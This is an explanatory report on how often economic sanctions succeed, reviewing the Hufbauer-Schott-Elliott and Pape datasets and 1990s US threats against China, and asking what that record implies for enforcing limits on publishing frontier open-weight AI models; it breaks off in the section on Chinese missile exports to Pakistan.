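# How often economic sanctions work, and what that implies for enforcing limits on the release of AI models

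## What sanctions are and what enforcing a limit on model release would ask of them

Economic sanctions are restrictions that one or more states place on trade, finance or other dealings with a foreign state, or with firms and people in it, for political ends. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, count about 600 sanction programmes in force worldwide in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, and estimate that sanctions of some kind affect about 27 percent of world trade. The United States accounts for almost half of all cases in most years.

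Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would limit the publication of the most powerful AI models and threaten sanctions against any state or firm that publishes one anyway. Researchers have counted sanctions cases systematically since 1985, and their best-known result is that sanctions succeed about one time in three. Whether that figure applies to this new use depends on what the researchers counted as a sanction and as a success, and on what a limit on publication would require of a target.

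### Senders, targets and instruments

The sender is the state or group of states that threatens or imposes sanctions, and the target is the state or firm whose conduct the sender wants to change. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes the TIES database of 1,412 cases. It defines sanctions as steps by which one or more countries cut back or break off their economic ties with another to make it change its policies. Under this definition, a tariff is a sanction if it comes with a demand, but not if it only protects domestic steelmakers. Felbermayr and colleagues use the Global Sanctions Database, which covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and leaves out unofficial boycotts, which China has often used.

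A sanctions case can have two stages. The threat stage begins when the sender objects to some conduct and declares that sanctions are possible, whether through an official's statement, a draft bill, or a law that makes sanctions conditional on what the target does. The imposition stage begins when the measures take effect. Some senders impose sanctions without threatening them first, and many threaten sanctions but never impose them. In TIES, 845 cases reached imposition and 567 involved only threats.

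The instruments differ in whom they affect. A tariff is a tax on imports, which makes the target's goods more expensive in the sender's market. Export controls require exporters to get a licence before they ship certain goods or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes the Entity List, an American export control that covers named foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. Anyone who wants to send them the specified items needs a licence. According to BIS, the requirement also covers re-export from a third country and transfers inside the target's own country, so a Chinese distributor holding controlled American chips may not lawfully pass them to a listed Chinese firm without a licence.

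An asset freeze blocks the target's access to money and property that banks and others hold within the sender's jurisdiction. Secondary sanctions penalize third parties for doing business with the main target. Senders use them because the target's trade tends to shift to other countries. Felbermayr and colleagues cite figures showing that China and India took 26 percent of Russia's crude oil exports in 2021 and close to 75 percent in early 2023, after European buyers had largely withdrawn. Total embargoes have become very rare. About 80 percent of the sanction regimes in force in 2023 contained no trade measures and relied on tools such as financial restrictions and travel bans.

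### Four aims, and what a success rate measures

States use sanctions for at least four purposes, and a single measure can serve several of them. Deterrence means persuading a target not to start something. Morgan and colleagues describe standing US threats to sanction any state that explodes a nuclear device or sponsors terrorists. Compellence means persuading a target to stop or reverse something it is already doing. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, the United States and its allies imposed extensive sanctions to make it withdraw. Economists tended to expect the economic cost to force a withdrawal within a year, but many political scientists doubted it. The allies went to war before the sanctions had been in place for a year.

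Denial takes away the target's means to do something, whether or not the target changes its mind. BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to alert the public to organizations that might divert American goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Requiring a licence for exports to listed organizations can slow a weapons programme even if the government behind it concedes nothing. Punishment harms the target for what it has already done. The sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were at least partly punitive. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that nearly all scholars expected the sanctions to do serious economic damage without inducing Russia to leave, and that most of them favoured severe sanctions anyway.

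A published success rate measures whether the target did what the sender asked. Morgan and colleagues record whether the target acquiesced, meaning it met all or part of the sender's demands, and whether it did so at the threat stage or after the sender imposed sanctions. The other possible outcomes are a negotiated settlement, a stalemate, and sender capitulation, in which the sender drops its threat or lifts its sanctions without getting what it demanded. The Global Sanctions Database classifies finished cases as total success, partial success, negotiated settlement or failure. It bases these classifications on public documents and the senders' own announcements, and a government that wants to end an old sanction has some reason to claim that it worked.

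Neither scheme has an outcome category for denial or punishment. If export controls delayed a weapons programme by five years but the target never changed its policy, the case would not be a success in a count of how often targets acquiesce, though the officials who designed the controls might be well satisfied.

The statistics cover deterrence only in part. Morgan and colleagues include explicit threats against a particular country in TIES, but they leave out standing threats against any country that breaks a rule. Most states never intended to test a nuclear bomb, for example, so counting each of them as a success would vastly overstate how well threats work. A standing threat enters TIES only once a country breaks the rule, after deterrence has failed. This choice is defensible, but it means that a government that quietly dropped a plan for fear of American law is not counted. The result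 is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases researchers can observe differ systematically from those they can't. There is one hint that deterrence may be the easier task. Felbermayr and colleagues find that sanctions meant to prevent a war succeed more often than sanctions meant to end one, though some of the prevented wars might never have started anyway.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

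The weights of an AI model are the numbers, also called parameters, that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 3 trillion. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their strongest models, or publish them for download. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. People often call such models open source, but as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, developers usually withhold the training data and the software used to train them. Frontier weights are those of a model at or near the highest capability of its time.

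A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can tighten the safety filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. It loses these controls once someone downloads the weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), users can then copy, alter, host and share the model beyond the developer's sight or influence. Websites that host models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can remove one, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. A motivated user can still look for a copy that somebody has stored or rehosted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a later fix.

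A state that controls the supply of chips cannot get back the copies of a published model, but it keeps some influence over how widely people use them, because running the most capable open models at full capacity can take equipment worth millions of dollars (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*).

Sanctions cannot undo the release of a model once its weights are published. Iraq could have left Kuwait at any time and asked for relief in return, but neither the developer nor its government can offer a concession that restores the earlier position. Sanctions imposed after publication can still punish the release and deter the next one, whether by the same firm or by others. If they cut off chips, they may also hamper the training of the next model.

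The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how little time a government can have to threaten sanctions before a model's weights are released. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot unveiled the model on Friday, October 23, 2026, offered it at first only through its own applications and paid interface, and promised the weights for November 4. Moonshot released them that day. A government that objected to this particular model and had not anticipated it would have had twelve days to make a threat, and Moonshot would have had to weigh the threat within the same period. A general rule announced well in advance would avoid the rush. It would also be much closer to a standing threat, and TIES does not count the successes of standing threats.

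Evidence about threats matters most for a limit on publication, and much of the research on sanctions does not supply it. The Global Sanctions Database records decisions to impose sanctions, so a success rate calculated from it leaves out every target that gave in before sanctions were imposed. Morgan and his collaborators built the TIES dataset because several scholars had argued that sanctions might work better at the threat stage, when a target can still weigh the likely cost and adjust. Felbermayr and colleagues suspect that large countries once got their way with small ones by threat alone, which would have kept some of the easiest successes out of any list of imposed sanctions.

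It is unclear whether enforcing a ban on release requires deterrence or compellence. For any single model it requires deterrence, because the weights are not yet public. But Chinese firms have steadily published strong models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so a sender would be asking them, or the government in Beijing, to give up an established practice, which is compellence. Beijing would probably see it that way too. Past attempts at compellence are therefore more relevant than they first appear, at least those where the target responded to the demand before any sanction took effect.

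### Who the target would be

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models in late 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models on a common index as of December 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, which a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released two days before the comparison date, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models.

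Sanctions could target the government that permits or encourages release. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and infers from its inaction that officials did not consider the releases up to the summer of 2026 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness", but in the same speech he also asked for security and controllability, and Webster thinks the government has not settled how to balance the two. It has reasons to allow open models, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may steer business to Chinese cloud services, and undercut American companies' prices while Washington restricts China's access to chips. A sender of sanctions would have to threaten a loss that outweighs these benefits, or persuade Beijing that the risk is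 greater than it had supposed.

A firm deciding whether to release a model openly weighs different considerations from a state. Open release brings a start-up attention, which helps it find investors and staff, and a company short of chips may struggle to serve all its users from its own servers anyway. Such a firm could be far more vulnerable to sanctions than a large state if it depends on foreign chips, customers or capital. TIES provides little evidence about this because every target in the database is a country. Sanctions often fall on companies, but the researchers recorded whether the government gave way.

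A firm that acts with its government's backing may be the hardest target for sanctions to influence. Backing ranges from public praise to contracts and money. In *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the ruling party's newspaper, People's Daily, celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and quoted a ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Such praise does not show that a state would accept any harm to itself on a company's behalf. But governments do sometimes shield large firms from the effects of sanctions, a possibility that Felbermayr and colleagues mention, and the sender then has to outlast the government's resources as well as the firm's.

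American developers such as Amazon and Reflection AI could also be targets. Reflection AI is a New York company with its own open model, Beam, and *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it has deals with several US government agencies. The US government could not put either company on the Entity List, because the regulation, as reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 744.11 license requirements*, rules out listing any US person. It would have to restrain them through domestic law, which this research does not count as a sanction. Sanctions against them would have to come from abroad. This is more plausible than it may sound, because the United States is the most frequent target in TIES, with 103 cases against it, as well as the most frequent sender.

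Averages across all sanctions cases are a poor starting point for estimating how often economic pressure changes the policy of targets like these over a demand like this. Felbermayr and colleagues show that senders tend to target countries much smaller than themselves, whereas the target here would be one of the world's two largest economies or a company based in one. China was the target in 3.2 percent of the cases in TIES, or about 45 cases in 61 years, and none of them concerned anything like the weights of an AI model. The closest parallel is the threats that American officials made against Chinese developers in 2025 and 2026, which are too recent to be strong evidence on their own.

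## 1985 to 1998: the one-in-three success rate and the dispute over it

Until the mid-1980s, most scholars of sanctions thought that they rarely worked. A landmark 1967 article by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung took its examples from Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence in November 1965 rather than accept majority rule. Britain had banned almost all trade with Rhodesia, but the government was still in power when Galtung wrote and stayed there until December 1979. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, writes that scholars in the 1960s and 1970s agreed that sanctions were less effective than military force.

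In the 1980s other scholars objected that this verdict rested on a handful of famous failures, such as the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1935 and the American embargo of Cuba. Such cases are famous partly because they failed. When a target gives in within months, the dispute ends and few people write about it, but sanctions against a target that holds out can stay in the news for decades. In 1933 Britain used sanctions to free six of its nationals whom the Soviet Union had accused of spying, and the episode lasted about a year. The famous cases therefore included too many failures to be a representative sample, which is another selection effect.

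### How the first large count scored a case

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, who had worked on sanctions at the US Treasury in the late 1970s, tried to correct this by collecting all the cases they could find since 1914. With Kimberly Ann Elliott, they published 103 cases in 1985 and 115 in 1990. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) defines a sanction as a government's deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations, or a threat to withdraw them, in pursuit of a foreign policy goal. This includes cutting off aid but excludes ordinary bargaining over trade or taxes, and it generally excludes export controls meant only to keep weapons and their ingredients from a country. Threats count even if the sender never carried them out, but only 11 of the 204 entries are of this kind.

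Each case gets two scores. The first, for the policy result, is 1 if the sender failed, 2 if the outcome was unclear but possibly positive, 3 if the sender partly achieved its goal, and 4 if it largely or entirely did. The second, for the sanctions' contribution to that result, is 1 if the contribution was negative, 2 if there was little or none, 3 if it was substantial, and 4 if it was decisive. A case counts as a success if the product of the two scores is 9 or more, which requires at least a 3 on each.

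In 1979, for example, the Arab League used sanctions to press Canada not to move its embassy in Israel from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem. The case belongs in the dataset because the demand was political. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* classes the goal as modest because it threatened neither Canada's government nor its armed forces. Canada agreed to leave the embassy where it was, so the case scores 4 for the policy result. It scores 3 for the sanctions' contribution, and the product, 12, counts as a success. A contribution score of 2 would have made the product 8 and the case a failure, even though the embassy stayed in Tel Aviv.

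The contribution score greatly affects the success rate. Hufbauer and colleagues calculate that 54 percent of cases would be successes if only the policy result counted. In Haiti, for example, the military ruler Raoul Cédras lost power in 1994, as the United States and the United Nations had demanded, so the policy result scores a 4. But Hufbauer and colleagues give the sanctions only a 1 for their contribution, because the sanctions set off a flight of desperate migrants, and the case counts as a failure.

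This second score depends on a guess about what would have happened without the sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* acknowledges that the score is subjective and relies on the judgments of scholars who had already studied each case. A 3 meant a "modest" contribution in the 1990 edition and a "substantial" one in the 2007 edition, although both editions use the same example, the suspension of Dutch aid to Suriname.

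### Success rates by period and by goal

The 1990 edition reported 40 successes in 115 cases, or 34 percent. The percentage comes from 41 successes in 120 entries, because some cases have two entries. The rate was far higher than the older literature suggested, and it soon entered political debate. In December 1990 Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably force Iraq out of Kuwait, though it might take one to two years.

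The American success rate fell below this average in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 2007 data, sanctions involving the United States succeeded in 14 of 28 cases (50 percent) that began between 1945 and 1969, but in only 13 of 54 (24 percent) that began between 1970 and 1989. The rate recovered to 34 percent in the 1990s. Hufbauer and colleagues point out that in the 1970s and 1980s targets could often find arms, finance or nuclear components elsewhere, and that many of the governments under pressure over human rights feared their domestic opponents more than they feared Washington.

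The 2007 edition covers 174 cases, listed as 204 entries because it splits those with more than one target, goal or phase. The overall success rate is again 34 percent, but the rates by type of goal differ greatly from those in the 1990 edition.

| Goal of the sanctions | 1990 edition | 2007 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 17 of 51 (33%) | 22 of 43 (51%) |
| Regime change (in 1990, destabilization) | 11 of 21 (52%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |
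| Disrupting a minor military adventure | 6 of 18 (33%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |
| Impairing military potential | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Other major policy change | 5 of 20 (25%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| All | 41 of 120 (34%) | 70 of 204 (34%) |

Sanctions with modest goals went from an average success rate to the highest, while those seeking regime change fell from the highest to average. New cases from the 1990s explain part of this change, but the 2007 edition also moved old cases between categories. It listed American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan over nuclear technology under military potential, where the 1990 edition had listed it under modest policy change. It also broadened regime change to include campaigns for democracy, and moved the 1977 American dispute with Brazil over human rights into that category. The success rate for any one type of goal is therefore much less reliable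 than the overall rate.

A second caution about the 51 percent for modest goals is that it may not mean targets give in more readily when the demand is small, as people often assume. Senders got at least part of what they wanted in 24 of the 43 modest cases, or 56 percent, barely more than the 54 percent for all cases. The modest cases differ because the study credits sanctions with the result in 22 of those 24. Senders rarely used military or covert action in such disputes, so there were fewer rival explanations. The high rate may reflect how easily researchers can credit sanctions more than how willing the targets were to give in.

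### Pape's recount

Robert Pape, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, re-examined each of the 40 successes in the 1990 edition. He credits sanctions with a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, if it did so after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and if no other explanation is more credible. He concludes that force settled 18 of the 40 cases, that targets made no meaningful concession in 8, that 6 were trade disputes, and that 3 are indeterminate. That leaves 5 successes in 115 cases, or just over 4 percent. Without the 30 entries that Pape thinks do not belong in the dataset, the rate is 5 in 85, or 6 percent.

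Pape's argument rests mainly on the 18 cases settled by force. In six of them, the target conceded nothing until it had lost a war. For example, India imposed sanctions in July 1948 on Hyderabad, a princely state that refused to join it, then invaded in September and won in four days. The sanctions seem to have added little, and the 2007 edition scores the case at 8, a failure. Five other cases ended in coups or assassinations with foreign backing. In the remaining seven, the target yielded to a military threat. Among these, Pape found what may be the clearest mistake in the dataset. Greek troops invaded Bulgaria in October 1925, and the League of Nations considered economic sanctions but chose a naval demonstration instead. By then Greece had already halted its advance, having learned that the Bulgarian attack it was answering had never happened. The 2007 edition still gives the case 16,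 the highest possible score, though one could call the League's discussion a threat of sanctions.

Pape's account of the Suez crisis is weaker. British and French troops landed in Egypt on November 5, 1956. The same day, the Soviet Union sent an ultimatum that hinted at a rocket attack. On November 6, the United States refused Britain dollar credits to pay for oil, and Britain and France accepted a ceasefire that day. Pape's own rule is that when military and economic threats come within days of each other, only what the target's leaders said at the time can show which one moved them. He relies on a secret telegram to President Eisenhower in which the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, attributed the decision to the risk of a major war and did not mention money. He also uses Treasury records to show that Britain lost $85 million of its reserves that week, not the $280 million that the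 chancellor, Harold Macmillan, claimed in his memoirs.

That is good evidence about the ceasefire. But Britain and France agreed to remove all their troops only in early December, and Pape acknowledges that the United States blocked British access to International Monetary Fund money in late November to speed up the withdrawal. Hufbauer and colleagues score the case at 12, which seems reasonable for the withdrawal, even if not for the ceasefire.

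Taiwan is the most convincing of the eight cases without meaningful concessions. In August 1976 the United States held up nuclear fuel and reactor licences to make Taiwan stop reprocessing spent fuel, which yields plutonium for weapons. Taiwan dismantled one plant in early 1977 but continued in a larger, secret one until 1988, by which time it had enough plutonium for at least ten bombs. The case also scores 16 in the 2007 edition, which is hard to defend if the aim was to end reprocessing.

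The Iranian hostage crisis is harder to exclude. The United States froze Iranian assets in November 1979 because Iranian students had seized the US embassy in Tehran, and Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Pape calls this successful Iranian coercion of the United States, because the United States returned about $11 billion, barred American firms from pursuing claims against Iran, and froze the assets of the deposed shah. The last two were real concessions. But the $11 billion was Iran's own money, and a freeze is supposed to end with the assets being returned once the target complies.

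The disagreement over the six trade disputes is about what counts as a sanction. Pape calls it a sanction when the United States threatens China over human rights and a trade war when it threatens China over copyright. He argues that a government in a trade dispute chooses whatever it expects to make it richer, while the target of a sanction has to decide whether a political aim is worth the money it will lose. Four of the six cases concerned compensation for foreign property that the target had seized. Hufbauer and his co-authors kept these cases because such disputes often had a political side during the Cold War. In practice, the two categories are hard to separate. When Finland's trade shifted westward in 1958, the Soviet Union suspended imports and payments, and the Finnish government fell that December. Pape considers this a dispute about the volume of trade, though he notes that Moscow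 also demanded for a while that communists join the government. The 2007 edition classifies the case as regime change.

In two of the three indeterminate cases, sanctions and force were each probably enough on their own. South Africa slowed traffic into landlocked Lesotho in 1983 and 1986 to make it expel refugees, and also sent commandos across the border. If Pape is right that the economic pressure alone would almost certainly have worked, the case is some evidence for sanctions, even if nobody can tell whether sanctions or force produced the result. In the third case, Canada obtained promises from Japan and the European Community about their use of Canadian uranium, but there is no sign that either changed its behavior.

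The five cases he accepts are mostly small. Two are Canada's embassy and the six Britons. In the other three, El Salvador agreed not to release three men convicted of murdering Americans, South Korea cancelled a reprocessing plant, and Nepal decided not to buy Chinese weapons. He doubts that sanctions were necessary in the two prisoner cases, and he credits them in South Korea only because he lacks firm documents for another explanation.

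Most of his corrections are persuasive individually, but he re-examined only the 40 successes and did not check whether any of the 75 failures had been judged too harshly. His recount could therefore lower the success rate but not raise it.

### Contributing to a result and causing it

Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had misread the purpose of the study, which was to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to a result, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his original findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The 2007 edition of the study still scores 37 of the 40 disputed cases as successes. It explains that a score of 9, which counts as a success, means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that the sender partly reached.

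David Baldwin, another political scientist, had proposed a far more generous standard in his 1985 book *Economic Statecraft*. He considers sanctions at least partly successful whenever the target suffers for refusing to comply, and he would also credit them for rallying voters at home or showing resolve to other countries. Pape objects that under this rule no sanction can fail, so no evidence could count against the claim that sanctions work. Hufbauer and colleagues also use a narrower standard than Baldwin's, counting only changes in the target's policies, behaviour or government.

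These differences over what counts account for most of the gap between 34 and 5 percent. Accepting Pape's account of the facts wherever he finds that the sender did not get what it wanted removes the eight cases without concessions, two trade disputes in which he says the pressure failed anyway, and Laos, where the United States ended up accepting the kind of coalition it had tried to prevent. That leaves 29 successes in 115 cases, or 25 percent. The rest of the drop, to below 5 percent, depends mainly on whether sanctions deserve any credit when force also played a part, and on whether disputes over trade and seized property belong in the count. Some of these cases also involve disagreements of fact, as with Greece in 1925.

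Pape's question of how well sanctions work without force is the more useful one for enforcing a limit on model release, because nobody proposes to invade China over model weights. Excluding every entry in the 2007 data that records military or covert action by the sender leaves 136, of which 48 are successes. That is 35 percent, practically the same as the overall rate. Pape would not accept all 48, and the coding misses some uses of force, such as the Tanzanian invasion that drove Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. Still, the result suggests that the one-in-three figure does not simply reflect wars and coups mistaken for sanctions.

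### Can the data predict which sanctions will work?

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott also used their cases to advise governments on when to use sanctions. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, tested this advice with ordered logit, a statistical method for ranked outcomes. Unlike a simple comparison of averages, it estimates how each factor changes the chance of a higher-ranked outcome while holding the other factors constant. Most of the relationships behind the recommendations were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced them.

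Two of the recommendations held only under certain conditions. Cooperation among senders was associated with less success, but only when no international organization was involved. Third countries that tried to undermine the sanctions succeeded only if the target had depended on the sender for imports. The first condition would matter for a coalition trying to restrain Chinese developers, since China can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. But Hufbauer and colleagues looked for a similar effect of international organizations in their larger dataset and did not find one.

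The models in their own analysis, which covers 184 of the 204 entries, explain only 15 to 24 percent of the variation between success and failure. A higher cost to the target improved the odds of success in every version. A modest goal raised the score for the sanctions' contribution but had no significant effect on whether the sender got its way, which fits the caution about the 51 percent figure. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict the outcome of a case from such variables.

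Even the finding about cost depends on how the cases are coded. Pape ran the same kind of test on his corrected list and found no significant relationship between a target's economic loss and its willingness to concede. Only eight of his cases involved a loss of at least 4.6 percent of national income. One of these, Nepal, was a success, and another, Lesotho, was indeterminate. Iraq lost 48 percent of its income to sanctions and did not concede.

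### How researchers would code a dispute over model release

Hufbauer and colleagues call a goal modest if it does not threaten the target's government or military capabilities and matters little on the target's own scale of national values. A demand that a Chinese company hold back one model for six months might qualify, but a demand that China stop publishing frontier weights altogether probably would not. Beijing has its own reasons to favour open models, and Hufbauer and colleagues may classify a goal as major when the target takes it more seriously than the sender does. The demand would then count as one of the other major policy changes, which succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for modest goals.

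If the sender argued that the weights had military uses, the case could be classed with the nuclear ones, under military potential. The success rate there is 31 percent, but outcomes vary widely. South Korea and Taiwan, both American allies, score 16, the maximum, while India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Economic Sanctions Reconsidered observes that sanctions lost their coercive effect once a country's leaders had made nuclear weapons an overriding goal, though withholding key components probably delayed such programmes by years. It usually classifies a case with several goals under the most difficult one, so a threat that mixed safety, military and commercial aims would not normally count as a modest goal, the category with the higher success rate.

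Pape would first ask what the sender was complaining about. If it feared that criminals or terrorists would use the model, the demand would be political and the threat a sanction. If it objected to distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) and wanted to protect its own companies' sales, the case would look more like his copyright example, and he would leave it out whatever its result. He also leaves out embargoes that the target cannot end by complying, because they are not attempts to coerce. A ban on chip exports that stayed in place whether or not China published weights would be one of these. The same ban would count as a sanction if the sender promised to lift it in return for China withholding weights.

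A threat against a company alone would fit neither scheme. Pape defines sanctions as coercion of a government. The 2007 dataset has a few targets that are not governments, such as the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, but none is a company.

China would be an unusual target because of its size. In 80 percent of the entries in the dataset, the sender's economy was more than ten times as large as the target's. Hufbauer and colleagues report that sanctions also succeeded about a third of the time in the other entries, where some senders controlled something the target badly needed. Their examples include American credit, which Britain needed in 1956, and Arab oil, which the United States and the Netherlands needed in 1973. Advanced chips might be a modern counterpart. But Pape counts neither the 1956 nor the 1973 case as a success, the first because of the Soviet ultimatum and the second because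 neither country changed its policy towards Israel.

If the United States threatened sanctions and Beijing then stopped its companies from publishing frontier weights, researchers might disagree about whether the threat had worked. They disagree about a similar case from 1965, when the United States tightly controlled its food aid to India to make the country invest more in farming. India did so, and the 2007 edition scores the case at 16. Pape counts it as a failure because India's food minister had told the American agriculture secretary about the new policy in July 1964, almost a year before the pressure began. Beijing also has security worries about open models and might restrict them anyway. Depending on how researchers read its motives, they could score the same decision at 8, which counts as a failure, or at 16.

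## 1989 to 2000: three American threats against China

Between 1989 and 2000 the United States threatened China with economic penalties over its treatment of dissidents, its tolerance of pirated music and software, and its sales of missile technology to Pakistan. The cases that Hufbauer and colleagues compared differ in almost every respect, including who was threatening whom. In these three disputes the United States was always threatening China, so the differences in outcome probably have more to do with what it demanded and threatened. But the disputes overlapped in time, and pressure in one may have helped in another.

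### Human rights and China's tariff status

In June 1989 the Chinese army crushed the pro-democracy demonstrations in Tiananmen Square. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and high-level visits, but many members of Congress wanted stronger measures. From 1990 they concentrated on China's most-favored-nation status, which meant only that Chinese goods paid the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. A 1974 law, written with Soviet limits on emigration in mind, made the status depend on yearly renewal by the president and gave Congress a chance to object.

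If China had lost its most-favored-nation status, the average American tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 7.5 percent to about 45 percent, according to Dumbaugh's *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status* (1998). GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *U.S. Government Policy Issues Affecting U.S. Business Activities in China* (1994) that the United States bought 32 percent of China's exports in 1992. American imports from China came to $27.4 billion that year, so the extra duties would have been roughly $10 billion a year if trade had continued unchanged. In practice, the new tariffs would have priced many Chinese goods out of the American market.

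Bush vetoed two bills in 1992 that would have made renewal depend on human rights and other conditions, and the Senate fell six or seven votes short of overriding him each time. Bill Clinton had attacked Bush's policy as a candidate, and he adopted the threat as president. *Executive Order 12850*, which he signed on May 28, 1993, allowed the secretary of state to recommend renewal in 1994 only if it would promote free emigration and if China was complying with a 1992 agreement on goods made by prisoners. The secretary also had to judge whether China had made "overall, significant progress" in five other areas: starting to adhere to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, freeing or accounting for people jailed for peacefully expressing their beliefs, treating prisoners humanely, protecting Tibet's religion and culture, and letting in foreign broadcasts.

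China made some concessions. It released Wei Jingsheng, its best-known political prisoner, six months before the end of a 15-year sentence, though it later arrested him again. The White House's *President Clinton Press Conference on Human Rights in China, 1994* (1994) reproduces a press conference on May 26, 1994, at which Clinton listed others. He said China had resolved all outstanding emigration cases, agreed on a procedure for disputes about prison labour, provided information on Tibetan prisoners, and begun talks about its jamming of an American radio station. He acknowledged that this was not the overall progress his order had demanded. He renewed the tariff status anyway and announced that it would no longer depend on human rights. The one new penalty was a ban on imports of Chinese munitions, mainly guns and ammunition.

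This was close to capitulation by the United States, although a generous coder could count the emigration cases as a partial success. In 2000 Congress voted to make China's normal tariff status permanent, which ended the annual debate.

American exporters had lobbied hard against the threat. In May 1993, 316 companies and trade associations wrote to Clinton that the prospect of withdrawal made trade and investment in China too risky and left the market to their competitors. They feared that China would retaliate against the $7.5 billion of goods they had sold there in 1992. A State Department official told GAO that China's other trading partners did not intend to raise their own tariffs. Chinese buyers could therefore have taken their orders to Europe or Japan.

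When a reporter asked Clinton whether he was bowing to big business, he said no, and mentioned the progress in China and the changed situation in Korea, where he was trying to stop the North's nuclear programme. These motives are hard to separate, but Chinese leaders had good reason to doubt long before the deadline that the tariffs would ever rise. Press reports cited by Dumbaugh describe a classified memorandum of September 1993 in which Clinton turned towards engagement with China, and senior American officials were visiting Beijing by October. The House of Representatives had voted 258 to 135 in 1992 to withdraw China's tariff status, but it rejected the same step by 318 to 105 in 1993.

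The demands were also a problem. China gave way on emigration and prison labour, where the Communist Party had little at stake, and hardly at all on dissent and Tibet. The threat was the same in each case, so its size and credibility cannot explain the difference. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has similarly argued that under Xi Jinping, quiet pressure can sometimes free a particular prisoner, but the party will not dismantle the system that keeps it in power.

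Clinton's explanation, which also served to justify his change of course, was that a large country in the middle of a leadership transition would be reluctant to take even a right step if everyone would attribute it to American pressure. An annual public deadline made that interpretation almost unavoidable.

Cooper Drury, who published a statistical test of Hufbauer's advice in 1998, studied these threats with Yitan Li in articles published in 2004 and 2006. They concluded that the threats had failed to improve human rights in China and that engagement would have been more effective. In separate work on American sanctions against China, Li argues that the target country's norms and beliefs affect whether sanctions work, and that senders should consider them. Li's explanation fits Clinton's remark about outside pressure, but it's hard to distinguish from the simpler explanation that the party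 was protecting its hold on power.

### Intellectual property and targeted tariffs

Chinese factories made many unlicensed copies of music, films and computer programs in these years. American law allows the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to raise tariffs on countries that fail to protect intellectual property. The United States threatened China with these tariffs three times.

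The first threat, in 1991, covered up to $1.5 billion of Chinese goods. In January 1992 China agreed to strengthen its patent and copyright laws and to join the main international copyright convention. In February 1995 the Trade Representative announced tariffs of 100 percent on $1.08 billion of goods. China announced retaliatory tariffs, but on the day of the deadline it agreed to raid the factories and set up task forces to enforce the law. In May 1996 the United States prepared tariffs on about $2 billion of goods. The two governments settled again in June, after China closed 15 factories that made pirated discs.

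China largely kept the promises it could meet by changing its laws. Enforcement was much weaker, because it depended on courts and local officials, some of whom profited from the factories. Two years after the first agreement, GAO noted that some people in Congress and the administration questioned how well China was carrying it out. The United States made its 1995 and 1996 threats because China had not enforced earlier promises, and in 2007 it was still complaining about Chinese copyright enforcement, this time to the World Trade Organization.

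All three threats could count as successes in TIES, since each agreement contained a real concession when it was signed. They would look less successful if measured by the number of pirated discs. Pape would exclude all three as trade disputes.

These threats were easier to believe than the one about human rights. The American film, music and software industries had asked for them, and the Trade Representative could target goods that American importers could buy elsewhere. Better copyright protection also posed no danger to the Communist Party. China wanted to join the world trading system, whose members would expect it to protect intellectual property.

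### Missile exports to Pakistan

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a set of export guidelines that the United States and its allies adopted in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. It is not a treaty, and China was not a member. In the late 1980s China developed the M-11, a missile whose range and payload just met those thresholds, and contracted to supply it to Pakistan. Most American intelligence analysts thought that Pakistan had probably made nuclear warheads small enough for the M-11 to carry.

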